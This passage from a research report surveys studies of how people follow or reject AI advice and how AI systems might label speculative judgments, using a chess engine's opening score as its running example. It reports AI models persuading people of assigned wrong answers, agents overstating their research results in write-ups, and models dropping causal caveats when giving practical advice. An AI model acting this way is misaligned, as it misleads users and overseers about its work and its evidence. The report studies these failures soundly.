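In these experiments, whether people followed wrong advice depended on feedback, which nobody can provide where there is no ground truth. The Caro-Kann player never learns whether +0.30 was correct. If the player behaves as people did in the second and third experiments, their trust in the engine's opening scores will stay about where it began, whether or not that trust is warranted. The player does get feedback on other things, such as tactical mistakes that opponents punish, and may base their trust in the opening scores on the engine's success with tactics.

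The test questions had answers, which limits the comparison. A participant could sometimes work out the physics or catch the assistant in a contradiction. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles every day, and the participant has to say when it was half its day 10 size. The answer is day 9, and models told to argue for day 5 abandoned that position in 54% of conversations. No such short argument can expose a wrong evaluation of an opening, so people may find errors even harder to notice there. On the other hand, people may hold their views more firmly on politics or ethics, which Jones and colleagues didn't test.

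Earlier experiments had found that people can sometimes judge an adviser without feedback. In one, participants guessed the dates of historical events, and they could have recognised an adviser as unreliable if it dated the US constitution to 1450. In another, people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works if their own answers are mostly right. Jones and colleagues removed this second clue by choosing questions so that participants had been wrong on half of them and the assistant disagreed with them on half. A good chess player may therefore learn more about an engine from its agreement than these students could learn about their assistant in the same way. But a player who is wrong about the Caro-Kann would also come to trust an engine that makes the same mistake.

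The setting may have exaggerated people's willingness to switch. Nobody paid the participants for accuracy, and the conversations took place in a single session. The models also tried to persuade people of their assigned answers, which an engine that misjudges an opening doesn't do.

### Wrong advice to experts and trained users

Students answering physics puzzles have little at stake, and experts might do better in their own field. Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people who worked in pathology, most with over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again, this time with estimates from a working AI system. The system's estimates were highly accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the others.

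When the experts had as much time as they wanted, the advice reduced their mean error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But it led to slightly more harmful changes than helpful ones around 25%, a threshold that matters for some genetic tests. Of the 560 second judgments, 38 (7%) moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side in line with bad advice, and 29 moved from the wrong side to the correct side in line with good advice.

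The 7% is a share of all judgments, including those where the system was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the system was wrong. But no group judged the images twice without AI, so some of the 38 changes may not have been caused by the advice. An expert who estimates 24% one week and 27% two weeks later has crossed the threshold without any advice. An older review cited by Rosbach and colleagues found similar rates, from 6% to 11%, in other branches of medicine.

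*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

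In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, counting trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong AI advice, the researchers estimated that the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but so may the timing, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar.

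Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. They put these rejections at 45.1% of trials for the public and 44.4% for the cadets, but the number of trials casts doubt on this. The cadets should have had about 519 easier rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the system. The advice would have been right in about 258 of these rounds, yet the paper counts 229 rejections. That would mean the cadets rejected 89% of the right advice, although they had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice. Most of these "rejections" were probably cases in which the cadet was already right and had no reason to switch. The figures for wrong advice don't have this problem, because they count only people who switched.

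How much automation bias researchers find seems to depend on the participants and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Of the nine that found it, five tested online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. The bias was much weaker in the few studies that combined experts with realistic tasks. People paid by the task have a reason to accept whatever the system suggests and move on. The Caro-Kann player, who has put twenty years into the opening, is more like the experts.

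### Why people follow advice in one case and reject it in another

The same person may accept a machine's advice on one task and reject it on another, partly depending on who they think is better at the task, so automation bias and algorithm aversion aren't fixed traits. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave people advice labelled as coming either from an AI system or from other people. The advice was identical under both labels and was based on the average answer of about 50 people. Participants changed their answers more often for the AI label when dating paintings, recognising cities or guessing incomes, and more often for the human label when detecting sarcasm. Most participants thought AI was better at the first three tasks, while 80% thought people were better at detecting sarcasm. Once they had decided to use the advice, they gave it about the same weight under either label.

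Those beliefs were about a whole type of task, so they could mislead people about particular questions. A player who thinks of chess as a single task at which engines are superhuman may defer to an engine about how club players will do in an opening as readily as about whether a sacrifice works.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that people lose faith in an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even when it still does better than people overall. It also cites evidence that users who see a system's strengths before its weaknesses rely on it more and make more errors. A review quoted by Kahn and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong output from systems that were consistently accurate than from systems whose accuracy varied. This may partly explain why strong engines are hard to use critically. Users who hardly ever catch an engine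 in an error have little reason to look for one and get little practice at it. A user who has just seen the engine overlook a fortress, however, may start to distrust it in positions where it is reliable.

Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 online participants to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to supply the right ones. Those with the extra work were more likely to accept wrong figures. Attitudes to AI, which the researchers had measured in a separate survey a week earlier, predicted performance better than anything else they measured. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall.

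That advantage probably depends on the task. Each participant could check the figure against the table in the company report, so scepticism could lead to useful checking. A player who is sceptical of the engine's +0.30 has no such table. The player can test more lines, but scepticism without further analysis won't make the player's judgment more accurate.

A system's errors can also make it harder for people to tell good advice from bad. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to decide, with help from an AI system, whether patients had a cold, flu or dengue fever. One version of the system had learned from balanced data, and the other from data with too many cases of dengue. Participants became better at judging when to rely on the balanced system, but the skewed one disrupted this ability and reinforced their tendency to neglect how rare dengue is. The study was small and used invented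 patients, but it shows how similar errors in a person and a system can reinforce each other. A chess engine that overrates space could similarly reinforce a player's existing dislike of cramped positions.

### Whether people add anything to the advice

Following some bad advice may be acceptable if the person and the system do better together than either would alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, teams of people and AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to do better than the people alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, as in the chess player's case.

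The experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues show what this can look like on single tasks:

| Task | People alone | People with AI-labelled advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating paintings | 65.7% | 77.5% | 76.6% |
| Recognising cities | 72.5% | 78.7% | 80.5% |
| Detecting sarcasm | 73.1% | 76.4% | 78.9% |
| Guessing incomes | 70.5% | 74.0% | 73.4% |

With advice, people did about as well as if they had always followed it. They sometimes didn't, so they must have rejected some wrong advice, but they also rejected enough right advice to cancel most of the benefit. The first two columns alone would make the team look successful. The pathology results are similarly incomplete, because they show that experts improved with AI but not whether they did better than the AI alone.

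These experiments usually give people a finished answer to accept or reject. Centaurs in Freestyle chess could also enter a move the engine had neglected and have the engine analyze it. The average result of these experiments may therefore understate what people can contribute by questioning the system.

### Which remedies help

Feedback on each answer is the best-supported remedy in these experiments. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, it cut the unhelpful assistant's success from 48% to 21%.

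Deciding before seeing the advice, as is often suggested, is not enough by itself to stop people from adopting wrong answers. In nearly all of these experiments, participants had already committed to an answer, because that is how researchers measure reliance, and many still gave up right answers. The students had also rated their confidence, and the aircraft task reminded people of their first answer before they made the final choice. An early commitment still makes disagreement visible and gives the player a record to compare with later evidence. If the player looks at the engine first, nobody can tell afterwards what the player's independent judgment would have been.

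The methods that improved reliance in Raees and Papangelis's review include second opinions and "cognitive forcing", a group of designs that make people think before they accept advice. Explanations that pointed to similar examples or to the features behind a prediction had no effect. The review doesn't combine the sizes of these effects, and most of its studies tested people without expertise in the task. A second opinion from another engine may add less than one from an independent source, since leading engines share training data.

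Giving people more time may reduce the damage from wrong advice. Pathologists made half of their estimates against a ten-second countdown. They moved an average of 54% of the way towards the AI's estimate with the countdown and 48% without it, as measured by a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1. They abandoned a right judgment after bad advice 19 times in each condition, but their average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Nineteen cases per condition are too few to be sure of that difference. The experiment also tested hurrying people, and asking unhurried people to slow down may not have the opposite effect.

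Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces another proposal, making people accountable for their decisions, to research on older kinds of automation. Where there is no ground truth, accountability can't depend on whether the decision was right. A coach could still ask a player to write down why they accepted or rejected the engine's verdict, and then check whether the player had tried the obvious replies.

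Chess players could also practise with feedback on positions that tablebases have solved. A player would judge a position, see the verdict of an engine without tablebase access, decide again and then look up the result. But engines make so few mistakes in these positions, as the tests of Leela showed, that a trainer would have to select ones the engine gets wrong. A player who saw too many of these might come to distrust the engine more than its record justifies. It is also unclear whether someone who learns to spot an engine's errors with only a few pieces on the board could spot them in the Caro-Kann.

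### Loss of skill

All of these remedies assume that the person has a judgment worth comparing with the system's, but relying on AI may weaken that judgment. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians who had worked with AI support for three months were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it than they had been before the system arrived. In another study, of 666 people, heavy users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower. The second result doesn't show that the tools were responsible, since people who dislike effortful thinking may use them more.

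A doctor who detects fewer tumours alone may still detect more with AI, so a loss of skill can be acceptable as long as the system works and is available. The loss does harm when the system fails, because the doctor is less able to notice the failure or work without the system. Losing skill also makes the doctor's disagreement weaker evidence that the system is wrong. In the earlier example, disagreement from a person who was right 70% of the time lowered the system's chance of being right from 90% to 79%. If that person were right only 60% of the time, their disagreement would lower it only to 86%.

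A hospital can detect such a decline by testing its doctors without AI, as the tumour study did, when the right answers eventually become known. The Caro-Kann player can't test their judgment of openings this way. If years of reading engine scores had weakened that judgment, the first visible sign might be that the player agreed with the engine more often, which would also happen if the player had been learning from the engine.

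## How AI systems can mark a judgment as speculative

Jones and colleagues found that students became wary of a bad adviser only when someone told them the right answers. Where nobody can do that, people depend more on what the system reports about its own judgments, which can include how confident it is in a claim and what supports it. If a chess engine gives only a score of +0.30 for the Caro-Kann, the player has to work out how confident the engine is and what the score is based on.

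### Confidence and backing

Confidence is an estimate of how likely a claim is to be true. Backing is the evidence behind the claim. Two equally confident sentences can have very different backing:

| Backing | Chess example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A forced checkmate with an answer to every defence | The proof may be about a different claim from the user's |
| Exact table | A seven-piece ending in a tablebase | The table may assume different rules |
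| Observed outcome | White's results in past club games | Other players may get different results |
| Partial search | An engine's score at depth 40 | The engine may have skipped the best reply or misjudged the final positions |
| Learned judgment alone | A network's evaluation without search | Nothing outside the network has tested the answer |

A claim that rests on partial search or learned judgment is speculative even if the system is 95% sure of it. If the system is well calibrated, about one in twenty such claims is false, and readers can't tell which ones from the figure. If the errors are independent, a plan that needs twenty such claims to be true has only a 36% chance of working (0.95²⁰). Proving ten of them would raise that to 60%.

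A judgment with backing still needs a stated confidence, because a proof may establish a different statement from the one the reader cares about. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra try to solve open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. One of its answers was correct for the question as written, but the question allowed a = 0, which made the equation in it impose no real condition, so the answer didn't solve the problem mathematicians had in mind. Similarly, a proof that Black can draw the Caro-Kann wouldn't show how often a club player will manage it.

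### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

The simplest way to get a confidence level from a language model is to ask for a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were spatial puzzles or precise calculations. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

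Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Getting more answers right also improves the Brier score, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

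Stated confidence is less reliable for small models and long answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy on long-form science questions.

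How researchers measure an AI system's confidence also affects how closely that confidence matches its accuracy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece and an AI system picks it out and places it. GPT-4.1 chose the right piece 53% of the time, but the probabilities it assigned internally to its choices averaged 97%. When the researchers separately asked it to divide its confidence among all the pieces, its confidence in the chosen piece averaged 55%, close to its actual accuracy.

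A model can be right on average and still be poor at telling its good answers from its bad ones. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect placement, GPT-4.1 gave higher confidence to the correct one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding similar-looking pieces raised its error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed its stated uncertainty. The model often switched to one of the lookalikes and stated almost the same confidence in it as it had in the right piece.

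Verbal hedges such as "I think" and "it is likely" are less precise. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each of 13 models uses each phrase at a consistent level of confidence, even if people would use it differently. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. They then averaged these estimates for each phrase.

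On a scale from 0 to 1, the average confidence for a phrase differed from the model's confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same set, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on a different set. Different phrases also expressed similar levels of confidence. Their ranking seemed stable across tasks, in most models largely because unhedged sentences kept the same rank. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out those sentences. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but little from whether it writes "probably" or "I think".

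A system could also show users how often its repeated answers agree. But agreement only measures stability, since a model that has learned a mistake may repeat it every time. Ranges can mislead in the same way. If ten runs of Stockfish put the Caro-Kann between +0.28 and +0.32, that range shows how much the runs vary, not how far the engine might be from the truth. A proper 90% range should contain the right answer 90% of the time and still be narrow enough to be useful.

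A separate checker's score can be better calibrated than a model's stated confidence. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) scored each answer by the share of its claims that passed an external check. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, was 0.093 for this score and 0.139 for the models' stated confidence.

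These figures will date quickly. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on newer models, and 44% of the effects had largely disappeared.

### Calibrating confidence without an answer key

Suppose a system assigns an 80% probability to each of 1,000 claims about chess openings. Its output is the same whether 800 of the claims are true or only 500, so no calculation on that output alone can show whether 80% is the right figure.

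Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, get around this by assuming that a second, possibly weaker, model is calibrated. In their example, a strong model forecasts whether investments will double in value. It gives 10% to half of them and 70% to the rest, for an average of 40%. The reference model gives 50% to all of them. If the reference is calibrated, half of the investments will double, so the strong model's forecasts are too low on average. The smallest correction raises them to 20% and 80%. If r₁ and r₂ are the true rates in the two groups, the correction lowers the Brier score by

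½[(0.1 − r₁)² − (0.2 − r₁)² + (0.7 − r₂)² − (0.8 − r₂)²] = 0.1(r₁ + r₂) − 0.09.

The true rates average 0.5, so r₁ + r₂ = 1 and the improvement is exactly 0.01, no matter how the successes are divided between the groups.

Correcting a model against a calibrated reference model works only when the two contradict each other, meaning that no pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated. Otherwise, Kong and colleagues prove, no correction is guaranteed to help. In tests on multiple-choice questions, they used early versions of three language models to correct the finished versions, and cut the calibration error by over 40% on common benchmarks. But the method depends on knowing that the reference is calibrated, which normally requires known answers, and nobody has a reference model known to be calibrated on the true results of chess openings.

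The usual alternative is to measure calibration on questions with answers and carry the correction over. This assumes that

P(right | stated confidence c, checkable question) = P(right | stated confidence c, uncheckable question).

A calibration correction fitted on one set of arithmetic problems can fail even on another set of arithmetic problems. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that corrections fitted on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, improved calibration on a harder set, but corrections fitted on the harder set generally made calibration worse on GSM8K.

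Khaitan's study shows how large the gap can be on open research questions. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and state a probability for each. They then excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or because the question was unclear. These are the results for the other 87:

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
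|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0% |

The model's stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 problems. It solved nine, which is still remarkable for open conjectures. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. The probabilities were still useful for choosing which problems to try first, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. But the evidence for this ranking is weaker than the evidence for overconfidence, because there were only nine successes and some were on closely linked problems.

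### Machine-checked proof as a label

Khaitan and colleagues could count the successes because mathematics has a strong form of backing, machine-checked proof. They translated each solution into Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every step of a proof. These translations and those for four further problems fill thirteen files, with about 13,000 lines in total. None contains an unfinished step, and the main theorems use only the standard axioms of Lean's mathematical library.

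An informal argument can hide an unfinished step. The model often mistook a plausible first step for a full solution. It gave one problem a 90% chance of success, but its approach depended on inequalities it couldn't prove. In Lean, such a gap must appear as an unfinished step or an explicit assumption.

A Lean file that passes the checker can still depend on assumptions. Lean's library lacks many concepts from geometric analysis, so for some of the harder results Khaitan and colleagues wrote the missing geometric facts into the theorem as named assumptions. Passing the check then shows that the conclusion follows from those assumptions. Most of the counterexamples needed no such assumptions, and readers can check them by hand.

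The checker also can't verify that the formal statement matches the original question. To test this, the researchers had one language model translate the Lean statement back into English and another compare the result with the source. This caught several errors, including a draft that left out a change of scale, which would have made one of the theorem's conditions meaningless. All thirteen files eventually passed, including the one for the question that allowed a = 0. The comparison couldn't catch that error because it was already in the written question.

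A "Checked in Lean" label should also list any outside assumptions the proof relies on and name whoever compared the formal statement with the problem people care about. That comparison is a judgment, but it is much easier than checking the whole proof.

### Research claims without a proof checker

Most research has no automatic checker like Lean. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models could invent a new training technique. Epoch compared the models' attempts with a recent human-invented method, unknown to them, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of that method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved.

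Epoch could measure the overstatement because it had the human result for comparison. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), AI agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the output. The agents did all the engineering unaided but made no substantial progress on the questions.

Working code and a finished write-up can make such a project look more successful than it was, so it is useful to label each claim separately. An AI system can report as observed outcomes that the code ran and that it produced a measured gain on a particular test. Claims that the method is new or will work elsewhere are speculative until someone has checked them.

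A label saying that a claim passed a check would mean little unless it named the checker, because checkers can disagree. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two automatic checkers on 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool to see whether the cited comments supported them. One checker found 28.8% of the claims unsupported, the other found 11.0%, and 8.7% failed both checks.

A false assurance can also do more damage than a false alarm, at least when another AI system reads it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from an analysis program, some of which were invented. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it.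 Having one model verify each note separately first raised its accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance.

A label can instead name the person who checked the judgment. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes study materials labeled as AI-written, with the name of the expert who checked them against the course documents. This works when the expert has something to check against. Adding a grandmaster's name to a chess engine's score of +0.30 would provide a second opinion, but the score would still be speculative.

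### How people respond to uncertainty labels

An older experiment shows what badly calibrated confidence does to users. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to recognise cities from photographs with advice from an AI system. The system was always right 70% of the time, but its average stated confidence differed between groups:

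| Average stated confidence | Advice adopted | Improvement in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

Only about a quarter of people using a miscalibrated system noticed the problem. In a second experiment, the researchers told people about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on each answer. About three-quarters then noticed, and people followed less of the overconfident system's wrong advice. But they also rejected more good advice and trusted the system's answers less, even though the answers were as accurate as before. Overall, the warning didn't improve their results.

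In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...". These made people less confident in a language model's answers and less likely to accept them, though the effect depended on the exact wording. In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues found that readers overestimated the accuracy of models' answers, and that longer explanations made readers more confident without making them better at judging the answers. Rewording the explanations to match the models' internal confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.

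More recent work suggests that simple labels have small effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. People rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and of those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. The researchers assigned the labels regardless of whether the answers were right, so the experiment doesn't show what accurate labels would do.

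One reason such labels can mislead is that people interpret confidence figures differently. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users, some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Her mistake is a good reason to show the system's confidence separately from the backing for its answer.

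The puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues shows how much depends on which answers carry the warning. They showed 210 people recorded moves by the AI system and asked what they would do next. In all but one group, people couldn't see the board:

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The system's usual message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| A precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
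| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges based on the system's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The usual message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

The well-targeted hedges worked only because the researchers knew which moves were wrong. When the hedges were based on the system's own uncertainty, people rejected many more right moves and only a few more wrong ones. If right and wrong moves were equally common, people would choose correctly 61% of the time with the description alone and 55% with these hedges added. The plain description helped because people could compare it with what they had asked for, whereas a hedge was only a warning to be careful.

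People often don't check a chatbot's references, however. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that fewer than a quarter of users hovered over or clicked them, whichever chatbot they used. References can also raise trust even when they barely support the claim, according to research cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026). In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people had to judge whether AI-generated answers were correct. Both AI-written explanations and passages from the source document saved them time, but the explanations made them rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones.

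Labels can help people decide what to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants used markings on individual words this way, though several complained that they couldn't tell where the certainty values came from. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that when an answer is long, users still have to decide which uncertain parts matter for their task.

AI systems may have the most trouble conveying that nobody knows the answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people almost stopped declining to answer questions once they could consult an AI system, though they were still free to decline. Paying them for accuracy didn't significantly change this. A chess player who sees an engine evaluate the Caro-Kann at +0.30 may likewise find it harder to conclude that the opening's true value is unknown.

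### Grading schemes and developers' rules

Other fields have long had to label judgments that they can't verify. Three well-known schemes keep the strength of the evidence apart from the estimate itself:

| Scheme | Strength of the evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Confidence from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how well it agrees | Words tied to probabilities, such as "likely" for 66–100% |
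| US intelligence assessments | Low, moderate or high confidence, based largely on the sources | Words tied to probabilities, such as "likely" for 55–80% |
| GRADE, for medical evidence | Certainty from very low to high | Size of a treatment's effect, with a range |

In the first two schemes, "confidence" means something closer to what this report calls backing. "Likely" also means different things in the two schemes, so an AI system that uses the word should print the number it stands for beside it. The US rules for intelligence analysts forbid putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

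GRADE may be the easiest to adapt. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from observational studies starts at low certainty. Reviewers then lower the grade for problems such as biased studies, conflicting results or patients unlike the ones in question. An AI system could grade a judgment by the type of backing it has, then lower the grade if the backing doesn't match the question. For example, a Lean proof would lose a grade if nobody had compared its statement with the original question. The climate panel's use of agreement transfers less well, because AI systems often learn from the same data.

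AI developers' published rules focus on how much confidence a model expresses. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to admit uncertainty and convey no more or less confidence than they have. A model could largely follow these rules without saying whether a claim came from a proof, a search or its own judgment.

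Models also hedge more in some settings than in others. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four leading models statistics about companies' use of AI that showed a correlation but couldn't establish a cause. The models pointed this out in 92% to 100% of cases when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for practical advice. Asking them to reconsider the judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships" brought the warning back in 71% to 100% of cases. The models could identify the weakness in the evidence, but they usually didn't mention it when someone was about to act on their answer. A system might avoid this by labelling speculative judgments in a separate step.

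### A worked label for two judgments

The label below applies these ideas to a chess verdict and a judgment about which research problem to attempt. The 82% is illustrative, but the record beside it comes from Khaitan's study.

| | Chess verdict | Research judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Black can force a draw in the Caro-Kann | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra can resolve this open conjecture in geometric analysis |
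| **Backing** | Partial search and learned evaluation, with no proof or exact table | The model's own judgment, with no proof yet |
| **Confidence** | Probable, but nobody can calibrate a percentage | The model states 82%, but solved only 3 of 8 problems that it put at 80–89% |
| **Known weak cases** | Fortresses, and slow positions where engines may share a bias about space | Arguments that depend on another unproved claim, and questions with missing conditions |
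| **What would check it** | A full solution, which is out of reach; trying other moves for both sides is a partial test | A proof or counterexample checked in Lean, and an expert's comparison with the intended problem |

The chess column omits Stockfish's 94% chance of a draw at +0.30 because a reader could easily mistake that prediction about engine games for the probability that the opening is a draw with perfect play. In the research column, the rate of 3 out of 8 comes from a small sample, so its 95% interval runs from about 14% to 69%. The rate also applies only to similar problems that get a similar amount of work.

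None of these studies tested the whole label, and Ciancarini and Pareschi found that explanation was among the topics chess researchers had explored least. The evidence for the separate rows is uneven and is strongest for a precise claim, since describing the chosen piece reduced acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 57% and barely reduced acceptance of right ones. Confidence labels had small effects in one experiment and did harm in another when they followed the system's own uncertainty. Researchers have tested labels that show sources, but those experiments didn't test whether people use the difference between a proof, a search and a learned judgment.

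Li and colleagues ran the closest test of the row on weak cases. They warned people that an AI was miscalibrated, and people then rejected good advice as well as bad. Naming specific weak cases might do less damage than a general warning, because users could still trust the system elsewhere. Researchers could test this in chess by showing players an engine's verdicts on solved endgames, with and without a label naming the engine's weak cases, and counting how often players accept wrong verdicts and reject right ones.
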